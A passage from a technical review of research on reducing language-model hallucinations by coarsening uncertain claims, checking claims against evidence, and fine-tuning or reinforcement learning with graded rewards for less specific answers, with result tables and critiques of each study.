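Coarsening beat deletion for every model, by an average of 21 percent on biographies and 13 percent on LongFact. The largest relative gain was 35.61 percent. In absolute terms, GPT-5.2's average risk fell by about 4 percentage points.

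GPT-5.2 was also the only model whose coarsened answers the judges liked less than the originals. It makes fewer errors than the others, so coarsening its answers often removed details without correcting anything important. The area compares coarsening with deletion, while the judges compared coarsened answers with the originals. Coarsening an accurate model's answers can therefore be better than deleting details from them but worse than leaving them unchanged.

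The area may also overstate the benefit of coarsening, because risk counts every claim equally but coverage weights claims by their information. Suppose one text contains a false claim and a true one with equal information, and another contains the same false claim and two true ones with half as much information each. Both have the same coverage, but the risk is 50 percent in the first and 33 percent in the second. Coarsening tends to produce texts like the second, with many claims that each carry little information. The prompt for the final text limits this by telling the model to leave out vague or uninformative claims.

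Part of the advantage comes from editing one claim at a time. When Goren and colleagues asked the model to revise each doubtful claim in one step, without first writing a series of broader versions, it did almost as well as with the full method. The full method reduced the area by a further 7 percent for biographies and 8 percent for LongFact, but made no real difference for gpt-oss-120b on biographies.

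Simpler methods did worse than selective abstraction. Goren and colleagues adapted DRAG to long answers by combining five complete responses. At the same coverage, its risk was 16 percentage points higher than selective abstraction's for biographies and 26 points higher for LongFact. Telling the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty as it wrote gave smaller gaps of 12 and 10 points. Adding a numerical confidence threshold to that instruction had no consistent effect. Mohamadi and colleagues similarly found that stating penalties barely changed the behaviour of the models they tested.

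Selective abstraction depends on the model's confidence ratings, which are often wrong. In one biography, gpt-oss-20b wrote that the film director George Cukor was born on 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota, and died on 11 August 1993. He was actually born in New York in July 1899 and died in 1983. At a threshold of 75, the program coarsened the birth date to "the 1890s", which is correct, but kept the wrong birthplace and date of death because the model had given them high confidence ratings. Raising the threshold to 98 removed both errors, but only 18 percent of the information remained, and the biography ended with the statement that Cukor was "an older adult" at the end of his life.

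Ratings in words still worked better than the alternatives. On biographies by gpt-oss-120b, a true claim got a higher rating than a false one 74 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for the best measure based on word probabilities, and 35 percent, worse than chance, for the probability that the model gave to "True" when asked whether a claim was true. Coarsening still beat deletion by 27 percent when Goren and colleagues used word probabilities for both, so its advantage does not depend on using ratings in words.

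Like Jiang and colleagues, they offer a way to choose the threshold from a target error rate. On average, the measured error rate came close to the target. The theorem assumes that claims are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. Claims from the same biography probably violate this, because a model that confuses two people will get many related facts wrong at once.

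### Checking claims against evidence

The methods so far measure how sure the model is. An AI agent, a system that searches for information and uses other tools, can instead compare a claim with the documents it has found. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such agents. For each claim in a draft, a program scores how well the evidence supports the original wording and one broader version. The program keeps the original wording if its score is high enough. If not, it uses the broader version if that passes its own threshold, and otherwise omits the claim.

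Huang and colleagues give 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported broader one, 0 for an omission and −1 for anything unsupported, then average over all claims. They chose the two thresholds that scored best on held-out questions, provided they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of the remaining claims were unsupported. They do not present the 10 percent limit as fully guaranteed, because they used the same questions to choose the thresholds and to check the limit.

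Huang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The answers contained 11,705 claims. The table below compares the method with simpler policies. The shares of original and broader claims follow from the totals they report. "Perfect choice" shows what a program could achieve if it always correctly identified which versions the evidence supported.

| Policy | Original wording | Broader version | Omitted | Supported, among claims kept | Score |
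|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the draft unchanged | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92.30% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 62.9% | 0% | 37.1% | 98.25% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 92.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 98.77% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen, with fixed thresholds | 75.5% | 18.0% | 6.5% | 99.34% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen, with chosen thresholds | 92.5% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 98.65% | 0.913 |
| Perfect choice | 92.3% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 100% | 0.936 |

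Choosing the thresholds on held-out questions mattered a great deal. The thresholds that the researchers had fixed in advance broadened 18 percent of claims, and most of those changes were unnecessary.

Coarsening added little. Deleting doubtful claims raised the score from 0.846 to 0.902, and also allowing broader versions raised it only to 0.913. Even a perfect choice would have coarsened only 2.2 percent of the claims. The evidence did not support 7.7 percent of the claims, and fewer than a third of those had a broader version that it did support. This may be partly because the program proposed only one broader version of each claim, whereas Goren and colleagues' models wrote more than four on average. The result also suggests that coarsening helps less when a capable model already has good evidence.

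The limit on unsupported claims probably had little effect here, because fewer than 10 percent of the claims in the unedited drafts were already unsupported. A developer who needs fewer errors would have to set a stricter limit, and the best thresholds would then be more cautious.

Huang and colleagues also ran smaller tests on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On 140 test questions, choosing the thresholds raised the score from 0.596 to 0.862 for GPT-5.4's answers and from 0.708 to 0.930 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The share of supported claims stayed at about 98 percent for GPT-5.4 and 99 percent for Claude. These tests compared the chosen thresholds only with the fixed ones and with a perfect choice, so they do not show whether coarsening beat deletion or leaving the drafts unchanged.

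### The cost of editing every answer

Coarsening an answer after it is generated takes extra computation for every question. Jiang and colleagues' full method needs 100 sampled answers, followed by several calls to a stronger model. DRAG needs fewer samples, but it has to generate the whole answer again for each one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts.

Selective abstraction avoids repeated sampling, but it needs a series of broader versions for every doubtful claim, and the biographies in Goren and colleagues' tests contained about 50 claims on average. They timed the method on ten biographies, processing the claims in parallel. It increased the average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b, and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b. Letting the models reason for longer before answering took about as long, at 231 and 89 seconds. For the larger model, longer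 reasoning reduced risk by less than 2 percentage points, whereas selective abstraction with a threshold of 80 reduced it by 17 points and kept 76 percent of the information.

Each extra step can also introduce mistakes. In a human check of 53 questions from Jiang and colleagues' method, 19 percent of the sampled answers covered by a broader claim should not have been, which makes the claim vaguer than necessary. The claims also missed 9 percent of the answers they should have covered, and a claim with this error may exclude the correct answer.

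Goren and colleagues found fewer faults in their own method. Of 582 steps from a claim to a broader version of it, 96 percent were valid. When the model combined more than 24,000 selected claims into new texts, it kept 96 percent of them in full, omitted 2 percent and changed the meaning of 46.

A trainer who uses the edited answers as examples has to do the sampling and editing only once, and the trained model can then answer in a single step. But the model will also learn the faults in the examples, including claims that the editing program made too vague and errors that it left in because the original model gave them high confidence.

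## Fine-tuning on the finest detail a model can support

Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to answer "1879" directly, so that no second program has to edit its answers. But this can only work if the model's internal state differs between dates it has learned and dates it is making up. Otherwise the model would have no cue for when to be coarse, and could at best learn to be coarse all the time.

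### What a model registers before it answers

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) looked for such a difference. The title refers to Grice's maxims, under which a speaker who is unsure about somebody retreats to a safer description. Someone who doesn't recognize the name Allan Peiper might still gather from the context that he is a cyclist, or at least a person.

The researchers took facts from eight Wikidata relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's owner, and turned them into unfinished sentences like "Allan Peiper was born in". They then had a language model invent similar names to replace the real ones, such as other Australian-sounding names for Peiper. They tested Pythia models, which were trained only on a public text collection called The Pile. This let them check how often each name appeared in the training data. In samples from each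 relation, the median number of appearances was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and at most two for invented ones.

As a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network represents every word as a list of numbers called activations. Srinivas and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to tell real names from invented ones. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, its AUC was above 0.90, and it worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. A second probe predicted whether the model was about to complete the sentence with something specific ("Victoria") or generic ("a region in Australia"). It did no better than chance in the early layers but was much more accurate in later ones.

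So the models represent both whether a name is familiar and how specific their next words will be, but they do not use familiarity to adjust how specific their answers are. They overwhelmingly gave specific places even for invented people, who have no birthplace. To rule out the possibility that a model's first word commits it to naming a town, the researchers supplied complete endings and measured how improbable each one was under the model. The larger models still rated a wrong town as more likely than a safe phrase like "his hometown", while the smallest did the opposite.

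Srinivas and colleagues propose, but did not try, "Gricean alignment", which means training or steering a model so that how specific its answers are depends on whether it knows the subject.

Their models are a poor guide to current chatbots. Pythia dates from 2023, and its developers trained it to continue text, not to answer questions. On the web, the words "was born in" usually come before the name of a place and hardly ever before "his hometown", so a model that imitates web text well will name a place no matter whom the sentence is about. Newer models that answer questions have the same problem, though to very different degrees. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and asked six widely used open models about them. The models failed to abstain 16.2 percent of the time when asked directly whether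 such a thing existed and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant. Over all the questions, the rate was 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

The probe for familiar names may also detect less than its AUC suggests. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that a probe is evidence about a model's knowledge only if it beats a classifier that sees only the question. In Kazei's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a probe that predicted whether the answer would be correct beat the best such classifier by about 3 percentage points at most. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly beat it by 7.4 points, and by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. Srinivas and colleagues made the invented names resemble the real ones, but they don't report comparing their probe with a question-only classifier, so it may partly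 recognise the style of names that a language model makes up.

Their probe also doesn't measure how much detail a model knows, because it only separates names the model has seen from names it has not. A model may have seen Mark Bils's name many times and know only the year he was born. It is easier to find out how much detail a model knows by looking at its answers.

### Choosing targets by agreement

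Ellinger and Groh ask the model each question 20 times, then fine-tune it to give the finest value on which at least 16 of the answers agree. If the answers name different days but at least 16 of them imply 1879, the model learns to say "Einstein was born in 1879." If at least 16 answers contain a usable date or place but fewer than 16 agree on even a century or a continent, the model learns to say "I don't know." The training is supervised and uses no reward.

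The method uses the agreed value whether or not it is true, even when Wikidata has the right answer, because training a model on correct answers it doesn't know can make it forget facts it does know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on facts it already knew and, in a separate run, on an equal mixture of known and unknown facts. When they tested it on other facts it had known before the training, it got 96 percent right after the first run and 78 percent after the second. Replacing the new names with random codes almost eliminated the forgetting, which suggests that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Training on an agreed value such as "1879" avoids this problem because the model already produces that value.

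Ellinger and Groh also keep the model's own phrasing. They replace the date or place in the sampled answers with the agreed value and use each distinct version as a training example. The questions ask when and where 1,640 famous people were born and died, with names taken from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. They held back a tenth of the people for testing. This table shows the percentage of each model's targets that were of each kind, rounded to whole numbers.

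| Target | LFM2.5 1.2B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3% | 18% | 32% | 30% |
| Month | 3% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| Year | 18% | 24% | 18% | 13% |
| Decade | 9% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Century | 21% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| City | 2% | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| Region | 2% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Country | 13% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Continent | 8% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| "I don't know" | 22% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

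The models differ so much that one set of examples could not have suited them all. The most common level of detail for dates was the century for LFM, the smallest model, and the day for Gemma. "I don't know" makes up 22 percent of LFM's targets but only 2 percent of Gemma's.

The researchers chose the threshold of 16 out of 20 in advance, then compared it with others on separate questions using the utility described earlier. Here that utility is multiplied by 100, so a correct full date scores 100, "I don't know" scores 0 and any error scores −100. Averaged over models and subjects, the targets scored 37.0 with 16 out of 20, 35.7 with 14 and 36.5 with 18. Requiring all 20 to agree lowered the average to 34.3 and left more than half the questions without a target. But Gemma's targets for dates scored 35.7 under that rule instead of 26.4.

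### Recognition as a second signal

Agreement is easy to count for dates and places because a program can check, for example, whether two days fall in the same year. Counting agreement is harder for questions such as who founded a company, so for six relations in GRANOLA-EQ, Ellinger and Groh tested whether the model could recognise a correct answer they supplied.

They compared each answer in the hierarchy with 20 wrong answers of the same kind and coarseness. A level passed only if the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than all 20 wrong ones under three wordings of the question. They started at the coarsest level, moved to finer ones until one failed, and used the last level that passed as the target.

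Few questions passed even at the coarsest level, so the test gave only 69 to 85 examples per model, compared with more than 3,000 from agreement. About three-quarters of those examples were at the coarsest level. Some questions may have passed by luck, since a model that knew nothing would rank the correct answer first about once in 21 tries. The test also measures only recognition. As Ellinger and Groh acknowledge, preferring the right founder to 20 others does not show that the model could have named the founder unaided.

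Even so, adding these examples raised LFM's share of correct answers by 5 percentage points for dates and 11 for places, although they carried only 5 percent of the weight in training. Utility rose only slightly, by 0.2 for dates and 1.0 for places. On their own, the recognition examples raised the utility for dates only from −73.5 to −67.7.

### Results for dates and places

The next table gives the utility of each method on the held-back people. Every column except the last uses the original model. In "May decline", the model is told to answer "IDK" if it is not certain, and in "Asked to adapt", it is told to give a broader answer when it is unsure of the details. DRAG combines 20 sampled answers. "Best fixed level" reduces every answer to a single level of detail, such as the year. The researchers chose that level after the fact because it scored highest on the test questions, an advantage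 no real developer would have.

| | Original | May decline | Asked to adapt | DRAG | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | | | | | | |
| LFM | −73.5 | −71.2 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral | −23.8 | −19.7 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen | 20.0 | 19.9 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma | −2.6 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| **Places** | | | | | | |
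| LFM | −34.1 | −27.9 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral | −12.0 | −9.3 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen | −19.3 | −7.7 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma | 19.2 | 20.9 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning improved on the original model in every case except Gemma's answers about places. That result fell from 19.2 to 16.5, but the drop is well within the margin of error, so it is safest to assume that training made no difference there.

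Ellinger and Groh also scored the answers without a penalty for errors. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how often each model was wrong, and that error rate together with the reported accuracy gives the share of questions it declined.

| | Dates: wrong before | Wrong after | Declined after | Places: wrong before | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 86% | 14% | 30% | 65% | 8% | 44% |
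| Ministral | 61% | 10% | 20% | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen | 39% | 19% | 10% | 59% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma | 48% | 36% | 2% | 40% | 39% | 0% |

The three smaller models made far fewer errors after training, but some also became very cautious. Ministral declined most questions about places, and its share of correct answers fell from 44 to 32 percent. Without the penalty, fine-tuning would have lowered the score for places in all four models and for dates in Qwen, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding errors.

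Comparing the fine-tuned models with the best fixed level tests whether they learned to adapt or only to be coarser, because a model that had only learned to drop the day from every date would score no better than that level. Fine-tuning was clearly ahead for Ministral's dates and for LFM's and Qwen's places. For LFM's dates it was ahead by only 0.1, and the best fixed level there was the century, so LFM gained nothing measurable over naming the century every time. Gemma would have scored almost twice as high on dates if a program had cut all its original answers to the year.

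This comparison also slightly favours fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model can say "I don't know" where the original would have answered, and cutting the original's answers to the year cannot do that. Ellinger and Groh say that they did not separate the effect of declining from the effect of coarsening. For LFM, one of their smaller experiments suggests that coarsening accounted for most of the improvement, at least for dates. They trained the model without any "I don't know" examples and tested it on a development set of other people. It scored 1.4 for dates, compared with 8.3 when the examples were included. Both scores are far above the original model's −73.5 on the test set.

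Another control rules out the possibility that LFM only needed practice at this kind of question. The researchers trained it on its own single answers, rewritten in the same way but left at their original level of detail, and its utility for dates fell slightly, to −75.6. Training it on the agreed values for the same questions raised its utility to 3.5.

DRAG and prompting did better than fine-tuning in some cases. DRAG had a clear lead on places with Ministral, but its leads on places with Qwen and dates with Gemma could be due to chance. DRAG also needs 20 samples per question, while the fine-tuned model answers once. It depends on the model's ability to combine those samples, and LFM sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead.

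Prompting barely helped the smaller models, but asking Gemma to adapt its level of detail gave its best score for places, significantly better than fine-tuning. The instruction helped much less for dates, but it is still worth trying before training a model as capable as Gemma.

### From dates to other questions

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on questions unlike most of those in training. These came from four GRANOLA-EQ relations they had held back (authors, spouses, owners and record labels), SimpleQA, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

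In some cases, fine-tuning replaced a wrong answer with a coarser, correct one. The original LFM answered that Jean Racine wrote the *Henriade*, which is by Voltaire. The fine-tuned version answered that a French author wrote it. The original Qwen gave the wrong name for the actor Paul Gross's wife, and the fine-tuned version answered that he is married to "a Canadian actress and producer".

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples do not show how common it is. Human annotators compared 200 pairs of answers. The fine-tuned answer was coarser in 65, equally fine in 80 and finer in 17. The rest contained an abstention or had no clear order.

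To test whether fine-tuning mainly coarsened uncertain answers, Ellinger and Groh measured the original model's confidence in each answer by the average log-probability of its words. Within each type of question, they then calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that fine-tuning coarsened an answer from the least confident quarter, divided by the same odds for the most confident quarter. A ratio of 1 would mean that confidence made no difference.

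When a model judge compared the answers, the odds ratio ranged from 1.31 for LFM on SimpleQA to 11.26 for Qwen on the new GRANOLA-EQ relations. If a model coarsens 10 percent of its high-confidence answers, it would coarsen about 13 percent of its low-confidence answers at the lower ratio and 56 percent at the higher one. LFM's adaptation on SimpleQA is statistically significant but close to negligible.

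All 12 combinations of model and dataset gave a ratio above 1, both on this measure and on a second one that combines Granuscore with length. Low-confidence answers might have had more detail to remove because they were finer or longer to begin with, so the analysis was repeated with an adjustment for the original answer's Granuscore and length. All 24 ratios stayed above 1, though four of them, all on TruthfulQA, became compatible with no effect. The models probably do coarsen their answers more often when they are less sure, but these results don't show that they stop at the right level.

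### Why Gemma got worse on new relations

All four models gave more correct answers on the held-back relations after fine-tuning. LFM went from 7 to 38 percent, Ministral from 12 to 36, Qwen from 20 to 53 and Gemma from 25 to 36. Many of these answers are broad, and the fine-tuned models still lost more often than they won against a stock reply such as "an author".

Ellinger and Groh also compared each fine-tuned answer with the original one. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, and they preferred the finer of two correct answers. Using the model judge, they found that fine-tuning won 46 percent of comparisons for LFM and lost 4 percent. It also won far more often than it lost for Ministral and Qwen, but for Gemma it won 14 percent and lost 47 percent.

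In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that Gemma lost, the original model had abstained and the fine-tuned model gave a wrong answer. The original Gemma declined 51 percent of the questions and got 24 percent wrong. After fine-tuning, it declined 3 percent and got 61 percent wrong. Training had, in effect, removed Gemma's good habit of abstaining. The smaller models did not have this habit before fine-tuning, when they abstained on fewer than 1 percent of the questions.

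Ellinger and Groh suggest that their agreement threshold may have made Gemma answer too readily, though they did not retrain it with a different one. The mix of training examples seems at least as likely a cause. Gemma can answer many questions about famous people, so its samples produced very few "I don't know" targets, and nearly every example trained it to give an answer. The questions about obscure books and record labels were much harder for it. A trainer could easily test this explanation by adding questions about little-known people, for which Gemma's sampled answers would differ from each other.

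### Agreement is not truth

The method assumes that an answer the model gives repeatedly is probably correct. But all 20 of Gemma's samples gave the wrong birth year for Harold Urey, and all 20 gave Jomo Kenyatta's place of death as Nairobi instead of Mombasa. The fine-tuned model repeated both errors. The method would have accepted them as training examples if the two men had not been held back for testing.

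Errors like these are common. On the questions the researchers used to compare thresholds, Gemma's targets for dates had a utility of only 26.4, although most of them give the exact day and score 100 if correct. Given the mix of levels of detail, this implies that roughly 30 percent of the dates were wrong according to Wikidata. Some of these may be correct dates that Wikidata records less precisely, but even a model that learned perfectly from these examples would have learned many errors.

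In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all of 15 further samples. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. This fits Gemma's results, since a greater share of a larger model's mistakes are ones that agreement between samples cannot catch. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated errors, which is no better than guessing.

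*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) offers an explanation. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training data often mention the two together, and the same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to see which errors depended on it. Errors that depended on it produced internal states much like those of correct answers. For a Llama model, various detectors reached an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors with no strong link to the name.

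Such errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14 percent of the model's answers, and nearly a third of its errors, about the people and things with the most Wikipedia views, but only 1 percent of its answers about those with the fewest. Ellinger and Groh's famous people are therefore a hard test of agreement in this respect, and the method might pick up fewer false targets from obscure people.

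The reliability of an 80 percent threshold also depends on the task. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, took 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 on a graduate-level science test. When at least 80 percent of the samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. The test offers only four choices, so samples can agree much more easily than they could on one date among thousands. But samples also agree on wrong answers to open factual questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet on a trivia test. For four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Claude Sonnet errors, three more samples all gave the same wrong answer.

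An obvious fix would be to drop every target that Wikidata contradicts, or replace it with "I don't know". Nobody seems to have tried this for coarse answers, but a similar comparison exists for abstention. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) fine-tuned six small models to say "I'm not sure". One version used example questions on which the model had low confidence, and the other used questions it had got wrong. When the two versions answered similar shares of the questions, there was no detectable difference in how often they were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, errors fell from 44.5 percent of answers to 16.4 percent with the confidence-based examples and 14.9 percent with the checked ones.

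Checking the examples may help so little because a model can learn to abstain on new questions only if it has some sign that it is wrong. Models that Cheang and colleagues trained to refuse did so on 82 percent of questions where the error had no strong link to the name, but on only 33 percent of those where it did. Removing false targets would still be worthwhile, if only to avoid reinforcing the errors, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from making similar errors about other people.

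Confidence is still useful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that measures of confidence typically separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a model that abstained enough to cut its errors from 25 to 5 percent also withheld 52 percent of its correct answers. They take this as an argument for hedging. It is also an argument for coarsening, because when the model wrongly doubts a correct date, the reader loses only the day and month instead of the whole date.

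### What a reward would change

Ellinger and Groh trained on examples, so the utility only indirectly influenced what the models learned. They used it to check their threshold, choose between training methods and decide how much weight to give the "I don't know" examples. The threshold applies in the same way to every level of detail, and the resulting target is sometimes not the one with the highest utility.

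Suppose that 15 of 20 answers give the same day and one more gives a different year in the same decade. Only the decade reaches the required 16, so the model learns to name the decade. If agreement accurately measured the chance of being right, the decade would have an expected utility of 9 and the day 50. A century on which exactly 16 answers agree would have an expected utility of −6, which is worse than "I don't know". A reward based on the utility would favour the day in the first case and "I don't know" in the second. It would also let a trainer change the penalty for errors without needing a new rule for choosing examples.

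A reward could also depend on whether an answer is true. But that would not automatically correct an error like Gemma's about Harold Urey, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong in the same way.

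## Reinforcement learning that gives credit for correct but coarser answers

Two training methods, InFact and SpeciaRL, use graded rewards of this kind, which can give credit for an answer that is correct but coarser than the finest correct answer. InFact rewards correct answers to factual questions, and SpeciaRL rewards correct names for what a photograph shows. Ellinger and Groh mainly wanted to stop models from guessing details. InFact and SpeciaRL are also meant to keep models from leaving out details they know.

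### How InFact scores an answer

Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named Honolulu, or even the hospital. They suspect that the model gives the broader answer because Obama's name appears with "United States" far more often than with "Kapiolani Medical Center". Needlessly broad answers are probably uncommon on the questions in GRANOLA-EQ, since PaLM 2-L rarely gave correct answers there that were coarser than the finest level.

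Cohen and colleagues trained their models on 3,000 questions, only a third of which came from GRANOLA-EQ. The rest were the questions mentioned earlier that have several right answers. Their hierarchies rank lists of answers by completeness, not granularity.

A correct answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j*, where level 1 is the finest. An abstention earns 0 and an error −1. For the question "Where was Luke Prokopec born?", the hierarchy is Blackwood, Caerphilly County Borough, Wales and the United Kingdom, so these answers earn 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50. (The hierarchy is wrong. Prokopec is an Australian baseball player from a different Blackwood, in South Australia. The reward would give a model 0.58 for "Wales" and −1 for "Australia".)

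The expected-reward rule from the earlier section shows what this encourages. With a penalty of 1, an answer with gain *g* beats abstaining if its chance of being right is above 1/(*g* + 1). That is 1/2 at level 1 and 1/1.707, or 0.59, at level 2. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of being right at those levels, the finer answer has the higher expected reward only if

2*p*₁ − 1 > 1.707*p*₂ − 1

so *p*₁ must be more than 0.85 of *p*₂. The same calculation gives the other levels.

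| Level | Reward if right | Chance needed to beat "I don't know" | Share of the next coarser level's chance needed to beat that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

This reward favors cautious answers, even though the method is meant to draw out more detail. Suppose a model is 60 percent likely to be right about a town and 90 percent likely to be right about the county. Naming the town has an expected reward of 0.20, while naming the county has an expected reward of 0.54.

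Like GRANOLA-EQ's own score, the reward depends on how many levels the hierarchy happens to list. Answering with the district instead of the town lowers the reward by 0.29, while answering with the United Kingdom instead of Wales lowers it by only 0.08.

### The preparatory stage

Reinforcement learning can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes writes it, and most of the models Cohen and colleagues used rarely abstain without further training. They therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, which they call structure tuning. The model first answers each training question. If its answer is correct but not at the finest level, the model learns to give a randomly chosen answer from the next finer level. If its answer is wrong, it learns to say "I don't know". Structure tuning leaves out questions the model already answers correctly at the finest level.

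This stage never teaches a model to give a coarser answer. A model that names the wrong town in Wales learns to say "I don't know", even if it could have named the country correctly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may teach a model to abstain when its answer was partly right. The next stage can reward a coarse answer, but only if the model still writes one.

### PPO and DPO

For the second stage, Cohen and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and found no significant difference. They used only DPO for the larger models because it needs less computation.

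The choice between PPO and DPO matters more than that comparison suggests, because PPO uses the size of each reward, while standard DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher. If the pairs are ranked by reward, DPO trains the model to prefer a correct town to a correct county, and a correct county to a wrong town, but the size of the gap between rewards has no effect.

In the example above, the town would win 60 percent of comparisons with the county, lose the 30 percent in which only the county is right, and tie in the 10 percent in which both are wrong. DPO would therefore push the model towards the town, while PPO would push it towards the county. The town needs only half the county's chance of being right under DPO, compared with 85 percent of it under PPO. The thresholds in the table apply to PPO, so they do not explain the results for the larger models.

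### What InFact changed

On GRANOLA-EQ, InFact raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.1 to 74.8 percent, counting correct answers at any level of detail. Informativeness, which gives less credit to coarser answers, rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Much of the accuracy gain did not require the new reward. Fine-tuning on only the most specific answers reached 71.5 percent accuracy and 58.0 for informativeness. A prompt asking for the most informative answer, or none if the model did not know, reached 71.2 and 56.8.

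These scores also suggest that the 8B model became more informative by being right more often, not by giving finer correct answers. Wrong answers add nothing to informativeness, so dividing informativeness by accuracy gives the average score of a correct answer, which was 0.87 before training and 0.86 after. In the 1B and 3B models, correct answers did become finer, with their average score rising from about 0.83 to above 0.90.

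Small differences in these results may not be reliable. For the 1B model trained with PPO, the reported informativeness (52.4) is higher than the accuracy (52.1), although informativeness should never exceed accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the models on five benchmarks without answer hierarchies. They report precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. Together these give the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong and the share it declined. The original model is treated as answering every question.

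| | Precision after | Right before | Right after (recall) | Wrong before | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1% | 53.5% | 47.2% | 46.5% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| PopQA | 65.5% | 38.5% | 35.9% | 61.5% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 59.4% | 34.9% | 26.2% | 65.1% | 17.9% | 55.9% |
| Natural Questions | 61.7% | 28.9% | 21.5% | 71.1% | 13.3% | 65.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 86.9% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 13.6% |

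Errors fell sharply, with a modest loss of correct answers, mainly because the model declined to answer. The result is therefore evidence about training models to abstain, not about training them to give coarser answers. Prompting, which takes less compute, came close to the same performance. With eight example questions and their finest-grained answers in the prompt, the model had a precision of 58.4 percent on PopQA and 55.7 percent on Natural Questions, and its recall was within about 2 points of InFact's on both.

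The two stages worked much better together than separately. On GRANOLA-EQ, either stage alone raised the 8B model's accuracy by less than 4 points, while using both raised it by almost 14. Without structure tuning, precision on TriviaQA was 59.5 percent instead of 70.1. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the original models' inability to abstain.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of the trained model's mistakes, 40 from each benchmark. The original model also got 84 percent of these questions wrong. In another 3 percent, the trained model abstained, but the automatic check missed it. In the remaining 13 percent, the trained model's answers were much longer than the original model's. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

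The training data would encourage this. Two-thirds of the questions have lists as answers, and for these the top level is always the longest. A finer place name isn't always longer. "Blackwood", for example, is both finer and shorter than "Caerphilly County Borough". Mixing the two kinds of question may therefore have taught the model to say more even when the question called for a finer place name.

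### Training on finer facts than the model knows

Another risk of structure tuning is that when a model correctly answers "Wales", the next training example names the county, even if the model doesn't know it. Ellinger and Groh contrast this with their own method, which reinforces only information that the model has already produced or recognised.

In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues described earlier, the model began to forget known facts only after one or two passes through the training data, once it started to learn the unfamiliar ones. Cohen and colleagues trained for 256 steps of 256 examples each, or more than 20 passes through 3,000 questions, which is probably enough for a model to memorise many of the finer answers.

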